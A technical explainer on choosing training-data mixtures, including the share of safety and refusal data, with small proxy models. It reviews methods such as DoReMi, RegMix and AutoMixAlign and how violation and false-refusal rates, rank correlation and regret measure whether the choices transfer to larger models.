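# Whether data mixtures chosen with small models give the right safety behavior in larger ones

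## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model learns from several sources of text, such as web pages, books, code and written examples of good answers. The data mixture is the proportion of each source in the training data. Training a large model even once is expensive, so developers often train many small models on different mixtures, then train the large model on the mixture that did best. They have mostly judged mixtures by how well the trained model predicts text. Safety training also needs a mixture, with some examples that teach the model to refuse harmful requests, but too many of these may make it refuse harmless ones. It is unclear whether small models are a good guide to how many of these examples to include.

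Suppose a team wants to fine-tune a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training sets; "70B" for short). It can pay for two training runs at that size and hundreds on a 1B model from the same family. The team tries safety data at 2, 5, 10 and 20 percent of the training examples on the 1B model, and 10 percent works best. Should the 70B model get 10 percent too? The team can do little checking with only two large runs, and before it does any, it has to decide what would count as a yes.

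### Where safety data enters training

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Meta's Llama Team (2024) reports in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* that it pretrained the largest model in that family on 15.6 trillion tokens. After pretraining, a model has learned a great deal about language and the world, but it does not yet follow instructions.

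Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training the model on example prompts, each paired with a response that the developers want it to imitate. Preference tuning usually follows. It uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one better and one worse, and makes the better one more likely relative to the other. For the safety data in *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), the model itself generates three answers to each harmful prompt and two to each benign one. A special instruction then makes it refuse each prompt once, so every prompt has at least one refusal to compare with the other answers.

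Each of these stages has its own mixture. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) defines a mixture as a list of nonnegative shares k₁, …, kₙ, one for each source, that add up to 1. A source's share is the probability that the next training example comes from that source. Because the shares add up to 1, raising the safety share lowers at least one other. In a run of fixed length, a change in the model's behavior may therefore come from the added safety data or from the reduction in other data.

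An SFT mixture that includes safety data usually has three ingredients: harmful prompts with safe responses, borderline prompts with helpful responses, and general data such as ordinary questions, writing tasks and mathematics. Borderline prompts are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. One example from the Llama Team is a request for advice on how to steal the spotlight from a best friend. The word "steal" might trigger a refusal, which the training example is meant to prevent.

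The default SFT mix in *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) has 10,000 examples, half of them safety prompts and half general ones. The safety half comes from two collections, WildJailbreak (33 percent of the whole mix) and PKU-SafeRLHF (17 percent), and the general half comes from four others, including mathematics problems (6 percent). *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) describes WildJailbreak as a set of about 262,000 pairs of prompts and responses. It includes harmful requests, both blunt and disguised, and harmless ones that copy their structure or style. A developer who counts the whole collection as safety data is counting these borderline prompts too. A strict count includes only the examples that teach a model what to do with harmful requests. Two teams could therefore each report a safety share of 50 percent and mean different things.

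The right response to them also varies more than the word "refusal" suggests. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe OpenAI's training examples, which allow a full answer when the request is harmless, a general answer without the dangerous detail when the topic is restricted, and a polite refusal with alternatives when no part of the request is safe to meet. To produce the examples, they give a reasoning model the prompt and the relevant safety policy, then record its reasoning and answer. They use a second model as a judge to help discard unsafe answers. They then remove the policy from the prompt, so the model being trained has to apply the policy without seeing it.

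### Violations and false refusals

Developers score the outcome with two percentages. The violation rate is the percentage of harmful requests that get a response breaking the safety policy. The false refusal rate, also called over-refusal, is the percentage of harmless requests that the model refuses. Lower is better for both. A model can respond safely to a harmful request without refusing it, so the violation rate and the refusal rate on harmful requests need not add up to 100%.

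Neither rate is useful alone. A model that refuses everything has a violation rate of zero, but the Llama Team, which calls such a model "maximally safe", also says it helps no one. A model can likewise get a false refusal rate of zero by answering everything, including questions about how to tamper with voting machines. If a team searched for a mixture that minimized only violations, it could choose one that produces a model that refuses almost everything, and the score would look perfect. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) pairs its harmful instructions with benign ones and measures both rates, because a low violation rate might otherwise reflect only indiscriminate refusal.

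So "the best safety share" is undefined until the team specifies how it weighs the two errors. It might add the rates together, count a violation as ten times as bad as a false refusal, or set a ceiling on violations and minimize false refusals within it. These rules can select different mixtures even from identical measurements of the same model. The rates also depend on the test prompts. A benchmark full of borderline prompts will give a higher false refusal rate than one made of cooking questions, so a comparison across model sizes only makes sense if both models are tested on the same prompts and scored by the same judge.

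### Small models as stand-ins

A proxy model is a small model that developers train to predict which choice will work best for a larger one, called the target model. In the opening example, the 1B model is the proxy and the 70B model is the target.

Proxies make it possible to search many mixtures with much less computation. As Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Strategies for Large Language Models*, the computation a search needs depends on the size of the model, the number of tokens in each run and the number of runs. The computation in one run grows roughly in proportion to parameters times tokens, so a single 70B run takes about as much as seventy 1B runs on the same examples. The number of possible mixtures also grows quickly. Three ingredients, with shares that move in steps of five percentage points, already allow 231. Two 70B runs would test less than one percent of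 these, while the computation for three or four would be enough to test all of them on the 1B model.

Developers often don't test every mixture on the list. They train small models on some of the mixtures, fit a formula that predicts the result of any mixture, and choose the one with the best prediction. Xu and colleagues observe that this choice then has to generalize from the mixtures the team tried to those it did not, and from the small model to the large one. A failure could come from either step. The Llama Team used a similar method for its pretraining data. It trained several small models on a mixture, used them to predict how a large model would do on it, repeated this for other mixtures, and then trained a larger model on the best candidate as a check.

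Developers tend to skip that final check because of its cost. *DataDecide* (2025) points out that the cost of training forces developers to try their options at small scale, and also makes it expensive to find out whether those trials led to the right decisions. The search results cannot show this, because some mixture always scores best on the proxy. Zaveri (2026) makes this point in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* about a related search, over training settings for image classifiers. The procedure guarantees a high score on the selection criterion, so only separate outcomes on the target are evidence that the choice was good.

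Without that evidence, developers often assume that mixtures keep the same ranking as models grow. Chen and colleagues find this assumption in DoReMi and similar methods, which tune the mixture on a small model and use it unchanged on the large one. They also find it in RegMix, which predicts the best mixture from many small runs. In RegMix's case, the assumption is called rank invariance. DoReMi sets the shares from a small model's excess loss, meaning how far its loss lies above a reference model's, where loss measures how badly a model predicts text it did not train on. Some other methods that predict from small runs allow the best mixture to change with the scale of training.

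### Four things "transfer" can mean

When someone says that a mixture "transfers" from a small model to a large one, the claim could be any of these:

1. The order is kept. If one mixture beats another on the proxy, it beats it on the target too. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, write this as a condition on pairs: the difference in loss between two datasets must have the same sign at both sizes.
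2. The best mixture is the same. The other mixtures may change places.
3. The proxy's best mixture is good enough for the target. It lies in the target's near-optimal region, which holds every mixture whose result is within a stated tolerance of the best.
4. The proxy predicts the target's actual rates. If the small model shows 4 percent violations at some safety share, so does the large one.

If small and large models rank the mixtures in the same order, they also share the best mixture, and a shared best mixture is good enough. However, a mixture can be good enough without being the best, and the models can share a best mixture while ranking the others differently. Predicting the rates exactly would guarantee all of these results, but a prediction that is off by a point or two can still put two close mixtures in the wrong order.

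The term "near-optimal region" is useful because measurements are noisy. With 500 test prompts, a true rate of 5 percent has a standard error of about one percentage point, so a team often cannot tell neighboring mixtures apart and has no reason to prefer one. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) applies the idea to loss and sets the region's boundary with a statistical test. Two neighboring mixtures belong to the same region if resampling the validation data does not separate them and both clearly beat the rest.

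Two numbers put these claims to the test. Rank correlation (Spearman's rho, written ρ) compares two orderings of the same mixtures. For n mixtures without ties, take the difference d between each mixture's place in one ordering and its place in the other, and compute

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Rank correlation is 1 for identical orderings, about 0 for unrelated ones, and −1 for exactly reversed ones. *Olmix* (2026), for instance, uses the rank correlation between small models and 1B models to measure transfer. Regret measures only how much worse the target does with the chosen mixture than it would have done with its best one. It is in the same units as the score, here percentage points, and is zero when the choice was right.

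The table below uses invented numbers. The score is the violation rate plus the false refusal rate, so lower is better. P, Q and R are imaginary 1B models, any of which a team might have used as its proxy.

| Safety share | Proxy P | Proxy Q | Proxy R | 70B target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 31 | 15 | 34 | 16 |
| 5% | 20 | 11 | 27 | 6 |
| 10% | 17 | 18 | 19 | 5 |
| 20% | 26 | 27 | 14 | 13 |
| Best share on this model | 10% | 5% | 20% | 10% |
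| Rank correlation with the target | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | |
| Regret | 0 | 1 | 8 | |
| Regret if the team tests the proxy's top two | 0 | 1 | 0 | |

The figure for R can be checked from the order of the shares, best to worst, which is 10, 5, 20, 2 for the target and 20, 10, 5, 2 for R. The 10 percent and 5 percent mixtures each differ by one place, the 20 percent mixture differs by two, and the 2 percent mixture is last in both. The squared differences add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/60 = 0.4.

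R is the better guide by rank correlation, since Q's ordering is unrelated to the target's. But a team that followed R would lose eight points, compared with one for Q. Rank correlation counts every swap, including swaps among mixtures nobody would use, and ignores how far apart the results are. Q orders the mixtures badly but happens to choose a share where the target does almost as well as it can. With a tolerance of two points, the target's near-optimal region contains the 5 and 10 percent mixtures, so Q passes the test of being good enough but fails the stricter ones, while R fails all four.

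The same gap between rank correlation and regret appears whenever people choose using a proxy. *The Challenges of Hyperparameter Tuning for Accurate Causal Effect Estimation* (2023) notes that reordering the losing candidates does not change regret but will probably change the rank correlation. *Which Model to Transfer?* (2020) gives the extreme case, in which all candidates perform equally well, so no ranking correlates with the outcome and every choice has zero regret. Conversely, Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, argues that even a high correlation does not by itself show how much a decision can lose. A perfect rank correlation does guarantee zero regret among the mixtures compared. Otherwise, one measure can be good while the other is poor, and regret is more useful to a team that has one model to train.

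The last row of the table shows how much a second large run can help. Wang and colleagues define top-k regret as the gap between the target's best candidate and the best among the k candidates that the proxy ranks highest. R's top two are 20 and 10 percent. If the team uses its two 70B runs on those, it finds the best candidate, and the loss of eight points disappears. For Q, the second run, at 2 percent, does not improve the result. The team does not know in advance whether its proxy is like R or like Q.

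P ranks the mixtures in the same order as the target but gets the level wrong. At 10 percent, its total is 17 and the target's is 5. This does no harm if a team only wants the lowest total, but it matters a great deal if the team has a ceiling, say no more than 3 percent violations. That team needs separate violation and false refusal rates, because a total of 5 might be 4 points of violations and 1 of false refusals or the reverse, and it needs them at the target's size. Every mixture might exceed the ceiling on P while several meet it on the 70B model. A search by loss alone avoids this problem because lower loss is better at any level, so it needs only the order.

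## DoReMi: setting shares from a small model's excess loss

DoReMi is one of the earliest methods that choose a mixture by loss alone, and researchers still compare later methods with it. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) designed it for pretraining, when developers want a model that predicts every source well and may not yet know what tasks it will be used for. It takes two small training runs and uses no benchmarks. The name stands for domain reweighting with minimax optimization, where a domain is a source of data.

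### The algorithm

A source can have a high loss because the model still has a lot to learn from it, or because the text is too unpredictable for any model to do well. DoReMi tells these cases apart by comparing the proxy model with a reference model that has already finished training. If the reference predicts a source well and the proxy does not, more training on that source should help. The excess loss is low if both predict the source badly, which probably means it is noisy, or if both predict it well, which means there is little left to learn.

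The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a small reference model on a starting mixture, for example one that gives each source a share in proportion to its size.
2. Train a proxy model of the same size. At every training step, draw examples evenly from all sources, compute the proxy's excess loss on each source, and raise the weight of the sources where it is high. Multiply each source's loss by its weight before updating the proxy.
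3. Average each source's weight over all the training steps.
4. Use the averages as the target's mixture. Resample the data in those proportions, train the target in the ordinary way, and discard the proxy.

In symbols, step 2 aims for

min over θ, max over α, of Σᵢ αᵢ [Lᵢ(θ) − Lᵢ(ref)].

Here θ is the proxy's parameters, αᵢ is the weight of source i, and Lᵢ is the average loss per token on that source. Like shares, the weights add up to 1. For a given proxy, putting all the weight on the source with the highest excess loss gives the maximum, so the goal of training is to reduce that loss.

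A mixture with only one source would be useless, so Xie and colleagues move the weights gradually, alternating a small update to the weights with a small update to the proxy. The weight update is

αᵢ′ = αᵢ · exp(ηλᵢ), then αᵢ = (1 − c) · αᵢ′ / Σⱼ αⱼ′ + c/k,

where λᵢ is the excess loss on source i in the current batch, η is the step size and k is the number of sources. The last term is called smoothing, and it keeps every weight at or above c/k. Xie and colleagues set η to 1 and c to 0.001 and did little tuning of either.

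DoReMi also clips the excess loss, replacing negative values with zero for each token before averaging. Suppose the proxy's loss is 0.4 above the reference's on one token and 0.4 below it on the next. The plain average is zero, but the clipped average is 0.2. A source can therefore show a positive excess loss even when the two models have the same average loss on it.

### The 2023 results

The main test used the Pile, a public collection of text from 22 sources. A 280M-parameter proxy model set the mixture for an 8B model, about thirty times its size. The two small training runs took 8 percent as much computation as the large one. *Aioli* (2024) points out that the small runs produce only a single fixed mixture.

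The baseline was an 8B model trained on the Pile's default mixture, which the Pile's creators had chosen by rules of thumb. On five language tasks, with one worked example in each prompt, the DoReMi model averaged 26.6 percent accuracy, compared with 20.0 percent for the baseline. The DoReMi model matched the baseline's final accuracy after 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000.

Loss also fell on all 22 sources, although most of them made up a smaller share of the mixture than before. Pile-CC, a collection of web pages, went from 11 to 61 percent of the mixture, while scientific papers from ArXiv went from 11 percent to less than half a percent. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model learns very predictable text quickly, so it needs few examples, and that it gains little from very unpredictable text. On this explanation, the mixture can include less of both kinds and more of the sources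 in between.

They then varied the size of the proxy and kept the target at 8B:

| Proxy that set the mixture | Accuracy of the 8B target (%) | Average loss of the 8B target |
|---|---|---|
| None (default mixture) | 20.0 | 1.64 |
| 70M | 21.1 | 1.53 |
| 150M | 22.5 | 1.52 |
| 280M | 26.6 | 1.40 |
| 1B | 22.4 | 1.54 |

Every proxy's mixture improved on the default, but the proxy closest in size to the target did not produce the best one. The 8B model did 4.2 points better with the 280M proxy's mixture than with the 1B proxy's, so the 1B proxy's mixture has a regret of at least 4.2 points. The 280M proxy's mixture was 61 percent Pile-CC and 10 percent OpenWebText2, another web collection, while the 1B proxy's was 12 percent Pile-CC and 33 percent OpenWebText2. Abstracts of medical papers made up 15 percent of the 1B proxy's mixture and 1 percent of the 280M proxy's.

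Xie and colleagues suspect that the optimizer caused the drop at 1B, because it seems to work less well on larger proxies. Their 1B proxy ended up worse than an ordinary 1B model on all 22 sources. If they are right, the drop comes from a flaw in this search method and is weak evidence about whether good mixtures change with model size.

Xie and colleagues also ran DoReMi for several rounds on a second dataset, the eight-source data for Google's GLaM model, using each round's mixture to train the next round's reference model. The second round's mixture did slightly worse than the first's on 280M models, but better on 8B models. They leave open why their mixtures transfer between model sizes, and how far.

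### How later work rates it

Held, Paranjape and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility*, compared nine ways of setting a mixture on the same data, with models from 550M to 4.1B parameters. They ran DoReMi with three starting mixtures and measured each model's loss on the correct answers to five benchmarks. The most reliable method was UniMax, a simple rule that spreads training as evenly as possible over the sources and caps how often any of them repeats.

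When DoReMi's reference model used shares proportional to each source's size, the mixture DoReMi produced was worse than those proportional shares. At the largest scale, it was worse on all five benchmarks. On mathematics, for example, the loss was 1.44 with DoReMi's mixture and 1.25 with the proportional shares.

Poor transfer from small to larger models explains little of this failure. DoReMi's mixture already lost on four of the five benchmarks at the smallest scale, where training used the same amount of compute as the proxy's. It had optimized the worst excess loss across sources, which was a poor stand-in for what the benchmarks measured. Translation was the only benchmark where the order depended on scale. DoReMi was ahead at the smallest scale, with a loss of 4.00 against 4.30, and slightly behind at the largest, with 2.44 against 2.39. The final gap is small and comes from single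 runs, but the lead shrank steadily as the models grew.

The starting mixture also affected the result. When the reference model was trained on equal shares, DoReMi's translation loss at the largest scale was 1.73 instead of 2.44. A team that uses the method still has to choose this mixture by hand before the search begins.

Chen and colleagues object on more practical grounds that the proxy must resemble the target in its architecture, training settings and data, so a team that changes any of these must rerun the whole procedure. This would be inconvenient for safety data, which teams revise whenever they find a new kind of attack. More recent work mostly fits a formula to the results of many small runs instead. The Olmo 3 developers chose their mixtures this way with *Olmix*, and *LinMix* (2026) uses RegMix and *Olmix* as baselines in its tests on 1B models.

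### Refusals as one of the sources

DoReMi's update works for any set of sources, so a team could include a collection of refusals among them. The example below uses invented numbers for three sources, with equal starting weights and a step size of 1. Unlike a real run, it ignores smoothing and keeps the excess losses constant.

| Source | Excess loss | Starting weight | Growth over ten updates, before rescaling | Weight after ten updates | Average over the ten updates |
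|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 0.30 | 0.33 | e³ ≈ 20.1 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Code | 0.20 | 0.33 | e² ≈ 7.4 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Refusals | 0.02 | 0.33 | e^0.2 ≈ 1.2 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

No source has a negative excess loss, and the raw weight of refusals grows a little. But it grows more slowly than the others, so its share falls after dividing by the total. Each update multiplies the ratio of web weight to refusal weight by e^0.28, or about 1.3. With smoothing at 0.001 and the same excess losses for thousands of steps, the weight of refusals would settle at about 0.14 percent, where the small amount that smoothing adds at each step offsets the decline. In a real run, the excess loss on web text would shrink as the proxy's loss approached the reference model's, which would slow the shift.

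A real collection of formulaic refusals would probably have such a low excess loss, though this is an inference, not an experimental result. Many refusals begin with an apology and continue in nearly the same words, so a small model soon predicts them about as well as the reference model does. The Pile has a similarly repetitive source, a set of computer-generated mathematics problems called DM Mathematics. Its share fell from 2 percent to 0.2 percent with the 280M proxy and to 0.04 percent with the 1B proxy.

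A small share of easy data may be enough for text prediction, but a model can learn how to word a refusal without learning when to refuse. Suppose a refusal is 20 tokens long, and the proxy's excess loss is 0.40 on the first token, which determines whether the response is a refusal, and zero on the other 19. The average is then 0.02, the same as in the table. Refusals still lose most of their weight, even though the proxy's excess loss is higher on that first token than on web text.

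Hard borderline prompts could have the opposite effect, though this too is inference. Their helpful answers vary much more than refusals do, and a proxy that has learned to refuse anything that looks dangerous would predict them badly. If the reference predicts them well, the excess loss is high and their weight rises. If the reference is too small to learn the distinction, both models predict them badly, and the algorithm lowers their weight as it would for noise. The same borderline data could therefore lose share in a search with 70M models and gain it in a search with 1B models. The result also depends on how the team divides its data. If a collection such as WildJailbreak is entered as a single source, DoReMi gives it one weight and cannot adjust its refusals and borderline prompts separately.

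The objective doesn't reward refusing harmful requests or answering harmless ones. Once the proxy model predicts the refusal data as well as the reference model does, the excess loss on that data is about zero, regardless of how either model would respond to a real harmful request. A reference model trained on few refusals is easy to match on this data, so a low share of safety data in the starting mixture may lead to a low share in the final one.

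At least one study has tested DoReMi with real safety data. In *CausalMix*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reran it on Tulu 3, an open collection of SFT data that they divided into five sources, one of them for safety. They trained 0.5B models on 100,000 examples and scored them on safety benchmarks, where higher is better. DoReMi's mixture scored 25.3 and equal shares scored 14.6. With 400,000 examples, DoReMi scored 26.6 and equal shares 27.8, so the advantage had gone. DoReMi did not cause the severe loss of safety here that one might fear from the worked example, but its benefit depended on the length of training even at a fixed model size. We also cannot tell from a single safety score whether violations or false refusals changed.

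### AutoMixAlign: learning the weights on the target

*AutoMixAlign* (Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues, 2025) applies excess loss to preference tuning on several tasks at once, such as helpfulness, coding and harmlessness. The tuning uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method.

They first train a specialist model on each task's data alone and record its loss on every example. Then they train one general model on all the tasks, with the objective

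min over θ, max over i, of the average over examples z in task i of max{L(θ, z) − L(θᵢ, z), 0},

where θᵢ is the specialist for task i. As in DoReMi, the task that is furthest behind gets more weight. The difference is that the general model also trains on the clipped excess loss itself. Once it matches the specialist on an example, that example stops affecting the training, which is meant to prevent overfitting on tasks that the model has already learned.

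The algorithm learns the weights on the target model, a 7B model called Zephyr, and changes them throughout training. It uses no small proxy, so the mixture does not need to transfer to a larger model.

One version draws equally from all tasks and multiplies their losses by the weights (reweighting), and the other uses the weights to decide how often to draw from each task (resampling). The table shows Corrado and colleagues' test with one helpfulness dataset and one safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF. They measured helpfulness with AlpacaEval, the percentage of comparisons in which a model's answers beat those of a fixed rival. They measured harmlessness as the percentage of non-toxic responses on ToxiGen, a benchmark built around hate speech.

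| 7B model | Non-toxic responses (%) | AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | 51.6 | 8.6 |
| Safety specialist | 100.0 | 6.7 |
| All data pooled | 99.99 | 6.9 |
| Equal draws from both tasks | 99.9 | 15.5 |
| AutoMixAlign, reweighting | 99.7 | 16.2 |
| AutoMixAlign, resampling | 99.99 | 16.9 |

Every mixture that included the safety data gave close to 100 percent non-toxic responses, so AutoMixAlign's gain was in helpfulness. When Corrado and colleagues added coding as a third task, pooling the data gave 99.9 percent non-toxic responses, while AutoMixAlign gave 99.8 percent with resampling and 95.9 percent with reweighting. AutoMixAlign again had the best average over all the benchmarks, but this time in exchange for a little harmlessness.

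ToxiGen also measures something narrower than the two rates a safety team needs. A model that refused every prompt would score 100 percent on it. The safety specialist's low AlpacaEval score may be a sign of excessive refusal, but AlpacaEval does not count refusals of borderline prompts.

In another experiment, the harmlessness scores did differ. Corrado and colleagues combined 10,000 safety examples with ten copies of the same 250 coding examples, and treated each copy as a separate task. The reweighting version draws equally from the eleven tasks, so one pass included only about 1,100 safety examples, and its share of non-toxic responses peaked at 90 percent. The resampling version soon raised the proportion of safety examples, and its share of non-toxic responses reached almost 100 percent.

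Here excess loss increased the share of safety data, but in the worked example it reduced that share. The type of loss may explain the difference. The loss in preference tuning depends on whether the model favors the safe response over the unsafe one, so predictable wording alone does not lower it.

Corrado and colleagues also tried a method closer to DoReMi. They averaged the mixture weights from a resampling run and trained a new 7B model with those averages fixed. With resampling, the average score over all benchmarks fell from 53.2 to 50.7, slightly below simple pooling. With reweighting, it hardly changed, from 54.4 to 54.1. Fixing the mixture weights can therefore lower scores even when the model stays the same size.

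AutoMixAlign avoids the transfer problem by training all of its models at full size. Training the specialists takes as many updates as one ordinary DPO run over all the data, and training the general model takes the same number again. For a 70B model, that would use both of the large runs available to the team in the opening example.

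## RegMix: predicting the best mixture from many small runs

RegMix trains hundreds of small models, each briefly and on its own fixed mixture, and fits a formula to the results. DoReMi instead takes its mixture from one much larger proxy model trained for a long time. *REGMIX* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) assumes rank invariance, meaning that mixtures keep their order across model sizes and training lengths. If they do, even models far too small to be useful can show which of two mixtures is better. RegMix can also predict any score a team can measure, so in principle it could optimize refusals directly.

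### The method

Liu and colleagues used 17 of the Pile's 22 sources, since copyright problems had made the other five unavailable. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Draw 512 random mixtures. The draws center on the sources' natural proportions but vary widely, so some mixtures are fairly even and others consist mostly of one or two sources.
2. Train a 1M-parameter model on each mixture for 1B tokens, and record its score. In the main experiment, the score was the loss on held-out web pages from Pile-CC.
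3. Fit a regression that predicts the score from the 17 shares.
4. Use the regression to predict the score of a very large number of simulated mixtures. A million predictions take less than ten seconds of processor time.
5. Average the 100 mixtures with the best predictions, and train the target model on that average.

The 512 small runs together take about 2 percent as much computation as training one 1B model on 25B tokens. Because no run depends on another, a team can do them all at once.

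Liu and colleagues tried two kinds of regression. The linear one is

y = ω₀ + ω₁x₁ + … + ωₙxₙ,

where y is the predicted score, xᵢ is the share of source i, and the ω's are constants fitted to the small runs. An extra percentage point of code always has the same effect here, whatever else is in the mixture. The alternative, LightGBM, adds up many small decision trees. Each tree sorts mixtures by thresholds, such as whether web pages make up more than 30 percent, so the effect of one share can level off or depend on the others.

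RegMix uses Pile-CC loss as the score because, across 64 models with 1B parameters, it had the strongest correlation with results on most benchmarks. The score does not have to come from one of the training sources. When Pile-CC was removed from the training data, LightGBM still predicted the order of Pile-CC losses on new mixtures for models with 1M parameters, with a rank correlation of 0.95.

### The test of rank invariance

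To test the hypothesis, Liu and colleagues fitted the regressions to the 512 small runs and used them to predict the ranking of mixtures not included in those runs. They then trained models of three sizes on the new mixtures and ranked the mixtures by the models' Pile-CC loss. The last two columns give the rank correlation between the predicted and actual rankings.

| Model size | Training tokens | New mixtures | Linear regression | LightGBM |
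|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1B | 256 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 60M | 1B | 256 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 1B | 25B | 64 | 0.88 | 0.97 |

The bottom row tests predictions on new mixtures and a larger model at the same time. LightGBM scores almost as well there as at 1M, even though the model is a thousand times larger. The mixture LightGBM predicted to be best also gave the lowest loss among the 1B models.

This is strong evidence for rank invariance, but only for loss on web pages and only up to 1B parameters. Liu and colleagues wanted to repeat the test at 3B but lacked the compute, since training 64 models on 50B tokens each would take 3.2 trillion tokens. The mixtures also differed widely, with Pile-CC making up less than 1 percent of some and more than 60 percent of others. Such different mixtures are easier to rank than similar ones, such as mixtures with 5 and 10 percent safety data. All the models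 were trained at the same learning rate, and the choice of learning rate can affect which mixture looks best on a small model.

The final mixture was 87 percent Pile-CC. On 14 benchmarks, a 1B model trained on it averaged 47.3 percent, compared with 45.1 for the Pile's hand-chosen default and 46.8 for DoReMi's mixture. A model trained on Pile-CC alone also averaged 46.8, so most of the gain over the default came from using far more web pages, which a team could have tried without any search.

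Liu and colleagues also compared RegMix's mixture with the human-chosen one on 7B models trained on up to 100B tokens. RegMix's mixture did better on most tasks and generally kept its lead as training went on. This is encouraging, but the comparison covers only two mixtures, whose performance already differed widely at 1B. It cannot show whether mixtures with closer results would keep their order at 7B, or whether some other mixture would have done better still.

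### How small a proxy can be, and how many a search needs

In *Olmix*, the Olmo 3 developers tested whether 1M-parameter proxies are too small. They trained proxies and 1B models on the same mixtures and compared the two rankings of the mixtures directly, without fitting a regression. They scored each model by its average bits per byte (the loss on the correct answer divided by the answer's length) over 52 math, code and question-answering tasks. The rank correlation with the 1B models was about 0.73 for 1M proxies and above 0.89 for proxies with 15M parameters or more.

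The apparent contradiction with RegMix comes from how the two teams count parameters. Liu and colleagues leave out the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Their smallest model has 256 numbers for each of about 50,000 tokens, which adds nearly 13M parameters. The Olmo developers concluded from RegMix's public code that its "1M" model is closer to 15M, a size that also worked in their own test. Their 1M proxy had only 16 numbers per token.

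The number of proxies that a search needed grew in proportion to the number of sources. For m sources, the Olmo developers recommend at least 3(m + 1) runs with a log-linear regression,

y = c + exp(a₁x₁ + … + aₘxₘ),

where c and the a's are fitted constants. LightGBM needed more runs than this to fit well, which may be why it did so well with RegMix's 512. By the same rule, an SFT mixture with three ingredients would need only twelve proxies, though the tests covered 6 to 24 sources and never used refusal rates.

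Two of their other results matter for a team with more than one goal. A separate regression for each task led to a better 1B model than one regression for the average score (0.765 bits per byte against 0.774). The 1B model also did better when the search penalized mixtures for straying from the sources' natural proportions than when it simply picked the mixture with the best predicted score. The regression is slightly wrong everywhere, so a search for the best predicted score tends to find a mixture that does worse than predicted. Averaging the top 100 mixtures, as RegMix does, also protects against this.

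Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *REGMIX-D*, get more information from each proxy by recording its loss at several points in training instead of only at the end. Their regression predicts the loss at the next recorded point from the training step, the mixture and the current loss. They use it to change the target's mixture five times during training. With 128 proxies, their 1B models averaged 47.93 percent on 13 benchmarks when the changes were planned in advance, and 48.15 percent when the changes were based on the target's own losses during training. RegMix with 512 proxies averaged 47.41 percent. Proxies with 1M and 120M parameters gave almost the same result.

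The version that uses the target's own losses needs an extra step because a 1B model has a much lower loss than the small models used to fit the regression. Zhao and colleagues convert the 1B model's loss to the small models' scale with a simple formula based on the ratio of the two model sizes. They still use Pile-CC loss as the score. To convert violation rates in the same way, a team would first have to learn how those rates change with model size.

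### Searching over fine-tuning mixtures

The case for small proxies is weaker in SFT, where teams often add safety data. In pretraining, the proxy and the target both start from random parameters, but in SFT they start from pretrained models that may have learned from different text. Li, Liu and Xing (2025) argue in *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* that the best data proportions for one may therefore be wrong for the other. They run their experiments on the target model itself and save computation by using less data.

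For each source i, they predict the loss on held-out examples as

Lᵢ = Cᵢ · (Nᵢ + kᵢ(N − Nᵢ)^αᵢ)^(−βᵢ) + Eᵢ,

where N is the total number of training tokens and Nᵢ is the number from source i. The term with kᵢ estimates how much the other sources help, expressed as an equivalent amount of data from source i. Eᵢ is the loss that would remain however much data the model saw. To fit the constants, they train the model once on equal amounts of every source. They then train it four more times per source, with that source at a third, half, twice and three times its original amount. Finally, they solve for the shares that minimize the sum of the predicted losses.

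Li and colleagues checked the method against a grid of 21 mixtures of general instructions, mathematics and code, on four models from 0.5B to 8B. On average, the mixtures it chose came within 0.66 percent of the grid's best perplexity (the exponential of the loss). The best shares changed with the amount of training data, which is evidence against using one mixture at every scale. However, models from the same family responded similarly to the mixtures, perhaps because they had similar pretraining data. If that is the reason, a 1B model from the target's own family may be a better proxy than the general objection suggests.

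The test on Tulu 3 included safety data as one of six sources. For Llama 3.1 70B, the method raised the safety share from 4.65 to 25.25 percent and cut mathematics from 58 to 13 percent. The table compares the original and optimized mixtures on perplexity for held-out safety data, where lower is better, and on a safety score, where higher is better.

| Model | Safety perplexity, original | Safety perplexity, optimized | Safety score, original | Safety score, optimized |
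|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.355 | 2.235 | 43.9 | 45.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2.433 | 2.239 | 53.5 | 56.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.214 | 2.231 | 47.4 | 52.7 |

When the safety share was more than five times as large, the 70B model predicted safety data slightly worse, but its safety score rose by more than five points. On Orca, an SFT collection with no separate safety source, the optimized mixture lowered the 70B model's average perplexity from 1.668 to 1.643 but also lowered its safety score from 51.1 to 44.3. Choosing between those two mixtures by loss would have favored the one with the lower safety score.

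The score is a weak measure of refusals because it averages accuracy on ToxiGen with accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common falsehoods.

RegMix fixes all of its mixtures before the first run, so many of its runs test unpromising ones. *ADMIRE-BayesOpt* (Chen, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) uses Bayesian optimization, which picks each mixture based on the results so far. It fits a Gaussian process, a regression that predicts a score for each mixture and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The next run uses the mixture with the largest expected improvement over the best result so far, which may have a high predicted score or a moderate but very uncertain one. Another version also picks the model size for each run, weighing the information the run would provide against the compute it would need.

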